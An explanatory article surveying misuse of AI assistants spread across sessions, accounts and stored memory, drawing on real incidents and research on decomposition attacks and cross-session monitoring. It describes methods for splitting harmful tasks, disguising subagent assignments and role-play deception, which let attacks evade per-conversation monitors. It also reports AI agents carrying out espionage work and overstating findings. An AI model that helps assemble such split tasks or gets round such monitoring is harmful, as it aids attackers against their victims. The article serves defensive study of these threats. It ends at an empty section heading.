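# Misuse of AI assistants across sessions, accounts and persistent memory

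## Why a check on one conversation can miss a harmful project

Cross-session misuse means using an AI assistant for a harmful project that is spread across different conversations, and sometimes across different accounts. The companies that run assistants check for abuse, but many of their checks cover only one conversation at a time. Someone who asks for one piece on Monday and another on Thursday, or for one piece from each of three accounts, may never have a conversation that looks harmful by itself.

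### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old Army Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven bystanders suffered minor injuries. Six days later, police announced that he had used OpenAI's ChatGPT to help plan the attack. According to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he had looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The public knows his questions mainly through a police briefing, and news reports disagree on one of them. Scripps News' *Investigators* says he asked how to buy a firearm without identifying himself, while CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police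 say* says he asked how to buy a phone that way.

Most of Livelsberger's questions were questions of fact that people also ask for ordinary reasons. Target shooters ask about bullet speeds, and families ask about fireworks laws in December. A reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) and got detailed answers to 21 of them in under eight minutes. ChatGPT refused the one about the ammunition needed to set the explosive off. A chatbot's answers vary between runs, so the test can't establish what Livelsberger received, but it suggests that nearly every question would pass if a safeguard judged it alone.

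*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses Livelsberger's case as its opening example of misuse spread over several sessions, but he may have typed all his prompts into one conversation. He asked everything on December 27, the day before he rented the truck, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police* (2025), and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports more than 17 prompts within an hour. If he did use one conversation, a check of the whole conversation would have covered the full pattern of questions. The case shows that separate factual questions can add up to a plan, but it is unclear whether any boundary between sessions hid the plan.

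Nobody has established how much ChatGPT's answers helped Livelsberger. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. Andrew Maynard, who studies technology transitions at Arizona State University, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that he saw nothing Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the model plainly should have withheld a list of guns able to ignite explosives. ChatGPT may mostly have saved him time, because with a search engine he would have had to sort through the results and read them.

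The physical evidence doesn't establish whether ChatGPT contributed to the blast either. Tom's Hardware called it "instrumental", a stronger claim than federal explosives investigators made. Kenny Cooper of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives said at the briefing that the initiating flame could have come from several sources and that his team could neither confirm nor exclude any of them, Scripps News reported. Cooper also did not know whether Livelsberger had decided against detonating the stronger explosives or had tried and failed. So even if one of ChatGPT's answers shaped the design, that part may not be what worked. The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck explosion*, a summary of the long report police published in November 2025, contains nothing on what the chatbot contributed.

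The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, doubted that government agencies could have flagged the queries beforehand. OpenAI's systems had received every prompt, but when the police gave their briefing, it was unclear whether any of the company's safeguards had been triggered.

### What the model receives and what the provider keeps

A session is one conversation, or one run of an AI agent, with its own context. The context is the text the model receives as input when it writes an answer: the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, any documents or tool results, and the developer's standing instructions. The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens (short fragments of text).

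Within a session, the model appears to remember what came before because, in the basic setup, the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains this process and says developers may include assistant turns that Claude didn't write. OpenAI's guide to conversation state likewise describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Both companies now offer to store the history on their own servers, but the model still works from whatever text it gets.

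A new session starts with only the standing instructions and anything the product carries over, such as stored memories or a project's files. Unless the product carried it over, a question about bullet speeds that the model answered yesterday does not appear in today's input.

Starting a new session clears the model's input but not the provider's records. The provider logs use under an account, which may be a person's login, an organization or an API key (the credential a developer's software uses to call the model). It can store that account's prompts, answers, times of use and past violations for as long as its retention rules allow. OpenAI, for example, saves the responses from one of its main developer interfaces for 30 days by default, though developers can switch this off.

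*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a paper on detecting misuse across sessions, builds its argument on the difference between an agent that starts afresh each session and an attacker who keeps every answer and can combine them offline. In a decomposition attack, someone deliberately splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, then puts the answers together. The finished product may exist only on the attacker's computer, where the provider cannot see it.

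### The usual safeguards, in the order they act

The first check is the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests as it composes its answer. This check needs no records beyond the current context, but without them the model cannot connect a request to a worrying part of the same project that came up in another session.

A classifier is a separate program, usually a model itself, that works alongside the main model and scores text for a particular kind of harm. It can score the prompt before the main model answers, or the answer before the user has read all of it. It needs the text of the current exchange and often the earlier turns of the same conversation. Providers then act on the score. Anthropic says in *Building safeguards for Claude* that it can steer a reply by adding instructions the user doesn't see, for instance when the user seems to be trying to generate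 spam or malware, and that in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether.

Other classifiers run after the model has replied. Anthropic uses both real-time and offline classifiers for the models it places under its stricter deployment standard. The real-time ones block uses of concern, while the more powerful offline ones search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). An offline classifier can be slower and more thorough because nobody is waiting for a reply. But it cannot stop the answer it examines, and it works only if the provider has kept the transcript.

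Account review comes last, over days or weeks. It requires a record of earlier flags tied to an identity, and an investigator usually needs the flagged conversations too. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes one such process for GPT-5 and later models, in which the company sorts requests by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to the model. An older page, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes a similar process. Anthropic tracks violations by user and customer, with thresholds that trigger automated action or human review.

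Refusals and most classifiers act as per-conversation monitors, which judge each request or session without regard to the others. Account review is a simple stateful monitor, which also uses evidence from earlier sessions. But that evidence is mostly a count of flags, and each flag comes from a check on a single request or conversation. If a user sends forty requests that all score low, the count stays at zero and no reviewer looks at the account. Adding account review to per-conversation checks therefore catches people who offend openly and often, but it does much less about someone whose requests are individually harmless, unless the provider also looks for patterns across unflagged conversations.

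### Who is behind the account

Looking for those patterns means deciding which conversations belong together, and accounts are only a rough guide to that.

The simplest case is one account used over many sessions. The provider already holds everything under one identity, but it must still work out which of several hundred harmless fragments matter, at a tolerable cost. Most published detection research starts from this case. Isak and Dressman assume the attacker keeps one user ID, and Brown and colleagues give their defender a stable identifier for each user.

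An actor who uses many accounts is harder to detect. Each account's history may look innocent, in which case a monitor that pools evidence by account fails for the same reason as one that judges each conversation separately. The provider needs linkage signals, which are evidence that two accounts belong to the same person or group. Isak and Dressman suggest payment instruments, device fingerprints, authentication tokens and IP addresses, which they consider harder to spread across accounts than user IDs, but they leave testing these signals to later work. Providers face the same problem whenever they ban someone, because that person may open a new account. OpenAI lets developers label each end user with a safety identifier, which OpenAI can block individually. On its *Safety checks* page, it reminds developers that such a block only works if they also stop the blocked person from opening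 a new account.

The reverse problem arises when many people share one account. A company that builds a homework app on an AI model may send thousands of students' questions through one API key. A reseller relay, an intermediary that passes many customers' requests through accounts it controls, does the same with less visibility. A monitor that pools requests by account could combine one student's question about oxidizers with another's about shipping parcels and wrongly infer a plot. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, suspicious traffic can also lead to an entire organization temporarily losing access if it hasn't labelled its users individually.

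Safety identifiers are meant to help providers detect misuse spread across several conversations. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them as a stable way to trace activity to one end user. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* says businesses may choose whether to pass user IDs, but should cryptographically hash any they do pass, which turns them into codes that don't reveal the person's name. In both cases, the provider relies on its customer to tell end users apart.

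### Precision, recall and false positives

Three measures describe how well a monitor works. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,010 accounts belong to people pursuing something harmful. A monitor flags 8 of those accounts and 100 of the other 10,000, for a total of 108.

- Recall is the share of real misuse that the monitor catches: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that it wrongly flags: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
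- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct: 8 out of 108, or about 7%.

When legitimate accounts are a thousand times more common than harmful ones, a monitor that flags 80% of harmful accounts and 1% of legitimate ones will be wrong about 93% of the accounts it flags. If the same monitor were run on 100 harmful and 100 legitimate accounts, it would flag 80 of the first group and 1 of the second, for a precision of almost 99%.

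Isak and Dressman tested a detector that judged each session separately and found a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 44.6%. Low recall is expected when no single session looks harmful. The high precision depends partly on the test set, in which half of the 336 scenarios were attacks. The figures are consistent with a detector that caught 75 of 168 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 168 harmless scenarios, a false positive rate of 1.8%. If one account in a thousand were harmful, that rate would reduce precision to between 2 and 3%. Three errors are too few to estimate the rate with confidence, though, and a live system might do better because some of the harmless test scenarios were failed attack attempts, which are probably harder to tell from real attacks than everyday use is.

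A low false-positive rate per conversation can also become a high one per user. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a user with a thousand harmless conversations has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Any rule that judges people by their whole history has to allow for this, or it will mostly pick out heavy users. Raising the threshold for action protects them but misses more people who are misusing the assistant.

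A false positive does more harm when it leads to an account-level penalty than when it blocks a single answer. A user whose answer is blocked can rephrase or give up. If OpenAI keeps blocking someone's clearly benign requests, it invites them to contact support with the request ID and a short description of the task. But in its guide to the GPT-5 checks, OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an individual safety identifier once it has blocked it.

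## How a harmful task is split into harmless-looking requests

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into several components, each of which also has ordinary uses. Ransomware, for example, needs code that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can make the victim pay to recover them. Backup software also needs code that encrypts files, and most people who ask an assistant for such code want it for something like backups. The harm comes from combining the components, and no single request has to mention the combination.

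Isak and Dressman write the goal as the union of its components, which makes assembly look easier than it is. The attacker has to know which components to ask for, in what order, and how they fit together. So whether splitting helps depends on the attacker's skill as well as whether the assistant supplies the parts.

### From mosaic prompts to automated attacks

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues used the term "mosaic prompts" for collecting permissible outputs from independent conversations and combining them into something the provider would have refused to produce. The user must already know how the pieces fit together, or learn it from the model. A filter that judges texts one at a time can't stop this, however accurate it is, because each text is permissible. The researchers concluded that providers should borrow from computer security by controlling who gets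 access and monitoring what users do, instead of relying on better classifiers. They argued from theory and worked examples rather than measurements.

In 2024 two groups automated the attack. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had a small language model write sub-questions, put them to a larger guarded model and combine the replies. Researchers usually judge a jailbreak by whether the guarded model produced a forbidden answer. This team instead measured how much closer the attacker came to the truth. If the attacker's own model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of p before the attack and q afterwards, the leak is q × log(q/p). Multiplying by q keeps the score low for trivial gains. A rise from 10% to 90% scores a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold.

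With Mistral 7B as the attacker, the average leak from decomposition attacks on hazardous biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, an established automated jailbreak. Safety filters flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack. On chemistry questions, the advantage of decomposition with the same attacker was small enough to be due to chance. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on such leaks must make the model less useful to honest users, who often need the same information.

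In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) divided harmful tasks between two models. Many such tasks have a hard but innocent part and an easy but malicious part. An attacker can give the hard part to a strong, guarded model and the easy part to a weaker, publicly downloadable model that doesn't refuse.

In one of their experiments, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, solved a programming problem without being told about the flaw, and Meta's Llama 2 70B then added it. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 test cases. Opus alone never succeeded, because it refused, and Llama alone succeeded in 2%. Llama still reached only 3% when it did both steps of the split task, so the gain came from Opus's skill rather than from splitting the task. The size of the gain also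 depends on the weaker model. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with Opus. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact percentages now matter less than how the work was divided between the models.

### Measuring what the strong model adds

If a weak model could have done the job anyway, the strong model's help made little difference. Brown and colleagues therefore define misuse uplift as a subtraction:

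misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model asked directly

Existing tests were poor at measuring how much splitting a task helps an attacker. On WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of questions without refusing, so an attacker had no reason to split them. To measure uplift, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models get wrong and guarded models refuse.

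They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 candidates that were harder and more plainly harmful. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong, permissive models agreed about the answer, then the 1,227 of those that a safety-trained Claude model refused. Last, they dropped every question that their weaker models didn't get wrong in at least four of five runs. Fifty biology questions survived, about 1% of the candidates. (An appendix to the same paper describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in all, so the starting number is uncertain.)

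In the attack, Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model from 2024, split each question, called the strong model up to twelve times, and combined the answers. Brown and colleagues also trained a better splitter using only harmless exam questions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Best jailbreak" is the highest score among four methods meant to trick the model into answering the original question.

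| Strong model (year of release) | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 (2025) | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

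Decomposition has its clearest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which resisted them best. A jailbreak did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked outright. Splitting a question loses some accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that it lowered scores on ordinary WMDP questions that the model would have answered whole, so it helps only when the model would otherwise refuse. Even then, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions and declined or failed on the rest.

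GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% is larger than the uplift. Asked directly, GPT-5 scored below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. The uplift is 50.6% minus the weak model's score, which was close to random guessing. If the questions have four options, as WMDP's do, guessing gives 25%, and the uplift is nearer 25 percentage points than 49.

The uplift would be smaller still for an attacker who can run a better model locally. Two of the models whose agreement served as the answer key, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, are free to download, so someone with the hardware to run them would have little need for GPT-5 on these 50 questions. Brown and colleagues reply that a weak model can stand in for a person without expertise, and that a provider's service may still offer more speed or better tools than a local copy. Both points are fair, but the result then measures help to attackers who lack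 a strong open model. A smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions showed less uplift, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

### One prompt, one conversation or separate sessions

None of this shows that an attacker does better by using separate sessions than by asking for all the components in a single conversation. Isak and Dressman tested this in August 2026 by changing only how the same components were delivered. They used two goals, a phishing kit (a fake login page with an email that lures someone to it) and an improvised incendiary device. An expert split each goal into components in advance. They gave the assistant the components in one prompt, in successive turns of one conversation, or each in a fresh session. If a component required a finished item from an earlier session, they could supply that item but no conversation history.

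The experiment tested nine models from 2025 and 2026 on two goals, using three delivery modes and 20 repetitions, for a total of 1,080 runs. The average attack success rate was 18.7% when the task was given in one prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% over separate sessions, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions, which is consistent with models refusing when they can see the whole plan. The increase from 26% to 37.4% is the best available estimate of how much a fresh context adds to the success rate.

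The averages hide large differences between models. Isak and Dressman report that separate sessions did not meaningfully raise success for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Across all three delivery modes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% on every scoring item for the incendiary device and on all but two for phishing. Those two items check only that the result has no "demo" or "sample" label. Strict refusals could explain these scores, but so could a failure to run the tools.

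The success rates also depend on how the runs were scored. A language model judged each run against a checklist, with eight items for phishing and six for the device. The researchers counted a run as a success if it met at least 50% of the items, so some "successes" are only half finished. The checklist also weights every item equally, although some missing items may matter much more than others. Isak and Dressman call the threshold and the equal weighting conventions that shift the absolute numbers. A stricter threshold could lower the three rates but not raise them, and it might also change the gaps between them.

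### Agents that direct other agents

An attacker can have an agent split the task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026), by a team that overlaps with the makers of the 2025 benchmark, presents what the team believes is the first distributed agent attack in the research literature. The researchers gave a full hacking task to an orchestrator agent, which planned the work and passed narrow assignments to subagents, describing them as routine engineering. Each subagent had its own context, and a database collected the results. In the scenario the researchers have in mind, each subagent would run under a different account.

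The orchestrator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and the subagents ran on the stronger GPT-5.2. Alone, the orchestrator solved none of ten hard tasks from Cybench, a collection of security exercises. With ten subagents, it solved 40.0% when it gave the assignments openly and 36.7% when it disguised them, so the disguise lowered the success rate only slightly. Using 20 subagents instead of ten reduced the rate to 20%. When the researchers used a strong open model, GLM-5, as the orchestrator, it solved 90% both alone and with disguised help. As with the biology questions, the benefit of using subagents shrinks or disappears when the attacker's own model is good enough.

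The disguise helped much more with concealment. A standard per-conversation monitor, running on GPT-4.1 mini, caught the distributed attack about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack, and the attackers typically completed more than twice as many actions before being detected. By then they could have carried out most of the break-in. When attackers split the task within one conversation, the monitor usually caught them while they were still gaining access.

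How much a monitor misses depends on what counts as catching an attack. In another experiment in the same paper, a campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. By that measure, a standard monitor on the same model caught 75% of distributed campaigns while wrongly refusing 2.7% of benign conversations, in traffic with ten benign conversations for every harmful one. Even a weak monitor has many chances to catch an attacker who sends dozens of requests. Cybench tasks are training exercises that providers have no particular reason to refuse, and the researchers treated them as forbidden only for the test. Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that groups related activity from different accounts.

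### Tasks built to be taken apart

Many earlier tests split up harmful tasks written for another purpose, which can leave pieces that still look harmful or that no real attacker would ask for. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) instead introduces a benchmark, DecompBench, that starts from 335 neutral actions an office agent can perform, such as querying a database or posting a message, and 101 hand-written outlines of harmful projects. Each outline is a graph whose arrows show which steps need another step's output. Filling in the outlines with suitable actions produced 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records.

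The design has four requirements:

- The whole task must be plainly harmful.
- It must take several steps that depend on one another.
- No step may be harmful by itself.
- A weak model without safeguards must be unable to do the whole task.

To check the last requirement, the researchers gave the undivided tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified not to refuse requests. The model refused none of the tasks but failed to complete any.

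GPT-4o then split each task into an average of about six subtasks. An agent received the subtasks one at a time. Its conversation history was cleared between them, but its changes to files and databases remained. Most of the scoring used automatic checks of that environment, and a task counted as a success only if it passed every check, a much stricter rule than Isak and Dressman's 50%.

Seven agents took the test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026. Six refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the same tasks were split into pieces, these six refused at least one piece in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. The share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%. Most of the remaining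 failures were errors in carrying out the work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were slightly less useful to the attacker than their makers' smaller models, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost nothing harmful in Isak and Dressman's experiment but completed at least 42.7% of the divided tasks in DecompBench. The two tests differ in subject matter, tools and the product through which the model ran. Developers train models to recognize familiar dangers such as phishing and firebombs, while a changed row in a company database could be routine or harmful. A model that resists divided tasks in one field may not resist them in another.

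Kothamasu and colleagues also ran the subtasks, one at a time, through three guard models, which are classifiers trained to detect unsafe text. The guards labelled about 97% of them benign. If the other 3% were spread randomly among the subtasks, a task with six subtasks would have about a one in six chance of triggering at least one flag. But a guard that flags such ordinary-looking instructions would probably flag many honest users too. Some subtasks also rely on files that earlier ones left behind, so a check of the instruction alone doesn't cover everything the agent acts on.

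### An espionage campaign and a purchasing department

Real attackers combine task splitting with other methods. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

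The group had built a framework that broke each intrusion into technical tasks for separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The framework tracked the attack's progress and combined results from many sessions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic wrote that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

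This case closely resembles the distributed agent attack that researchers built half a year later, but it doesn't show how much splitting the task contributed. The operators also lied to Claude, posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to cooperate. Some sessions were not innocuous, since Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value and recorded the progress of the attacks, including the stolen credentials, in files that let operators resume later. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, but it did not say how the work was spread over those accounts. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented credentials that didn't work, which caused problems for the attackers.

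Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated now used the same operating model, helped by publicly available software. It also described a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split its work over multiple sessions so that no single session revealed its full intent. Safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group later test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

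The same publication describes a case with hardly any technical content. A user who identified as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, likely for Russian government and defence customers. The work fell into five streams, including magnetic sensors, solar wafers and the construction of a hospital for a National Guard unit. Claude looked up suppliers, drafted requests for quotes in three languages and prepared tender documents, all routine tasks for a purchasing department. Anthropic wrote that such activity is hard to identify because the individual requests seem mundane.

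But the manager also had Claude help write briefings for the bureau's director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A monitor could have identified the scheme from one such briefing alone. If the manager had written the briefings without Claude, Anthropic would have seen only price enquiries, supplier searches and tender forms. Anthropic banned the account and set up extra monitoring for attempts to open new ones.

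## What stored memory and agent workspaces add

An attacker who splits a project across separate sessions has to save each answer, keep track of what is still missing and paste the right pieces into the next session.

Many products now carry information from one session to the next for every user. Persistent memory is information that an assistant stores in one session and can use in later ones. An agent workspace is the set of files, instructions, tools and project state that an AI agent can return to across sessions. Both spare users, including those with harmful aims, from explaining the same things again. They also leave a record that a monitor may be able to read.

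### Kinds of stored state

Stored state takes several forms, which differ in who writes them and how easily the user can check them.

| Kind | Who writes it | When the model receives it | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts about the user | The assistant, or the user on request | In later chats where they seem relevant | Usually, though a summary may omit details |
| Past chats | Nobody separately, because the old conversations are the store | When the user asks, or when the assistant searches for context | Yes, in the chat history |
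| Project files | The user, or an agent with permission to edit | In sessions that belong to the project | Yes |
| Standing instruction files | A user, a developer or the agent itself | Usually at the start of every session | Yes for whoever controls the workspace, but not always for that person's customers |
| Agent skills (saved instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a recurring task) | A user, a developer or the agent itself | When a task calls for the skill | As for instruction files |
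| Databases and other records written by tools | A tool that the agent calls | When a later session looks them up | Only with access to the database |

ChatGPT draws on the widest range of these. As of October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It keeps updating a broad summary of the user's circumstances, whereas an older version kept a list of separate facts. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks useful information out of a user's chat history. Users can read the summary and often see a list of sources under an answer, but OpenAI warns that neither is complete.

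Claude saves memories as separate topics while the user is still chatting, so if a user mentions a changed deadline, Claude can use it in the next conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that users can read, edit or delete every topic. Paying users can also have Claude search their old chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Every project has its own memory, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. Cowork, a product for handing over whole tasks, also uses Claude's chat memory when it runs in the cloud, but not when it runs on the user's own computer.

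Gemini's basic version leaves more to the user. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users type facts into a settings page or ask Gemini to remember them. A second feature, Personal Intelligence, adds past chats and connected apps, including Gmail, Google Photos and YouTube. In March 2026 Google offered it only to adult subscribers in the United States who used Gemini in English. A Google overview from July 2026 describes it as optional and says users can choose which apps to connect.

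These consumer features mostly store notes about a person, such as their job or how they like their emails written. The attackers in Anthropic's recent case reports relied more on instruction files, skills and working records.

### What attackers keep between sessions

The clearest example is a group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. It saved its target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of each intrusion, so a new session could resume a campaign midway. The group targeted about fifty organizations, and its thefts included student data from an education-technology company. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates at a school of computing.

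The agents also used the saved records in later work. After each sweep for exposed systems, they added their findings to a project memory, which widened the list of targets for the next sweep. Other agents looked for flaws in network appliances and checked each idea against a knowledge base that the group had built up. One such workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A lead agent divided jobs among subagents that ran in parallel, and thirteen more agents collected documents on a schedule, even while the operators were away.

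Anthropic's account shows how the group worked, but not how much the saved records helped. The operators also had training, custom tools and a capable model, and nobody ran the same campaign without the records for comparison. The records clearly removed the need for a person to remember how far the campaign had progressed.

Standing instructions matter more in influence operations, where the work is repetitive and the messaging must stay consistent. Anthropic found operations that reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In one, which it links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an operator ran a Claude persona named "Deadshot" on a private platform. The persona's setup included a master file describing "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The operator also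 managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss one.

Another operation used a shared agent platform on which each workspace had its own long-term memory files. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators filled the files with lists of banned words and approved sources, rules for managing accounts, and ways to avoid detection. One operator loaded the movement's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing material without a person directing every session. Anthropic observes that in setups like this, the people producing content don't need to coordinate or even know each other, which leaves fewer messages for investigators to find.

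Skills can automate even more of the routine work. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used agents to run its phishing and to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the Claude Code skills behind these workflows.

Reusing instructions isn't suspicious by itself. In Kenya, one person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 political tweets that were meant to look spontaneous, and used the same template to promote retail brands. A monitor that searched for repeated instructions would flag this operation, but it would also flag many marketing agencies.

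### Whether memory changes what the model refuses

Stored facts could also make a model more or less willing to help. The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. If an assistant saved such a claim as a fact about the user, every later session could start from it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which stored memories influenced unrelated conversations and made models more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. But a more sycophantic model may still refuse to help someone build a weapon.

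Stored memory might also make an assistant more likely to refuse, if it shows the assistant the rest of the plan. In Isak and Dressman's experiment, attackers did best when each session started with no history.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that a specially trained model writes when it finds signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In internal tests on difficult cases that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases where the user might harm others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. The practical gain depends on the starting rate, since a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of cases or from 60% to 91%. OpenAI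 also trained the model to use the notes, so the improvement doesn't come from the stored text alone.

The summaries differ from ordinary memory because OpenAI selects their contents for safety. They show that the right notes can make a model more careful, but not what happens when the notes describe the user as a friendly chemistry teacher. An experiment could measure that by keeping the harmful request fixed and changing only what the assistant remembers about the user. Without such results, there is little evidence that personalization weakens refusals.

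### Stored state as a place to look

An attacker who stores work for convenience also gathers in one place what would otherwise be scattered across sessions and accounts. GTG-10007's campaign records contained its targets, stolen credentials and progress. A monitor with access to such a file wouldn't have to infer the plan from many harmless-looking requests.

Instruction files can help a per-conversation monitor, because their text enters the context of each session that uses them. Splitting a task hides its purpose from a monitor that sees only one part, but the file can reveal it. The "Deadshot" file stated its purpose outright and was still used in hundreds of sessions, so a clear statement of purpose doesn't guarantee a quick ban. Anthropic says it found the operation through internal investigations, which leaves open whether any automated check had flagged the file earlier.

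Providers can also check information before they store it. Google says Gemini won't save something if Google's systems detect a possible violation of its terms. This should stop a user from saving an openly harmful instruction. But if the check judges each entry alone, it has the same weakness as a per-conversation monitor.

The safety summaries go further by carrying evidence from one conversation into the next, which makes them a stateful monitor. OpenAI says that limited safety uses of context continue in rare, high-risk situations even when Memory is off, so users can't avoid the summaries by switching off personalization. So far the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, the focus of much of the research on decomposition attacks. The summaries can also contain errors, and an error can affect every conversation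 that uses the summary. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

Ordinary memory is a poor substitute for the transcripts because providers design it to be selective. ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail. By default, Claude leaves out politics, religion and health, and it never saves a person's criminal history, even on request. Anthropic presents these limits as ways to handle sensitive information, but they also exclude facts that an investigator might want. If the provider still has the conversations, a user's stored memory is most useful as an index to them, because it is short and may show which projects the user keeps returning to.

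Records written by tools raise a different difficulty. An agent can leave state behind in a database row, a shared file or a queue of scheduled jobs, and often nothing connects the stored value to the prompt that produced it (Azarafrooz, 2026, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*). An agent might read a secret setting in one session, summarize it in neutral prose for a weekly digest in the next, and attach the digest to an outgoing status update in a third. Azarafrooz calls this semantic laundering. A monitor could read all three records and still not recognize the secret, because nothing marks the digest as coming from a protected source. The paper also introduces a benchmark for cross-session detectors.

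### Stores on the user's own machine

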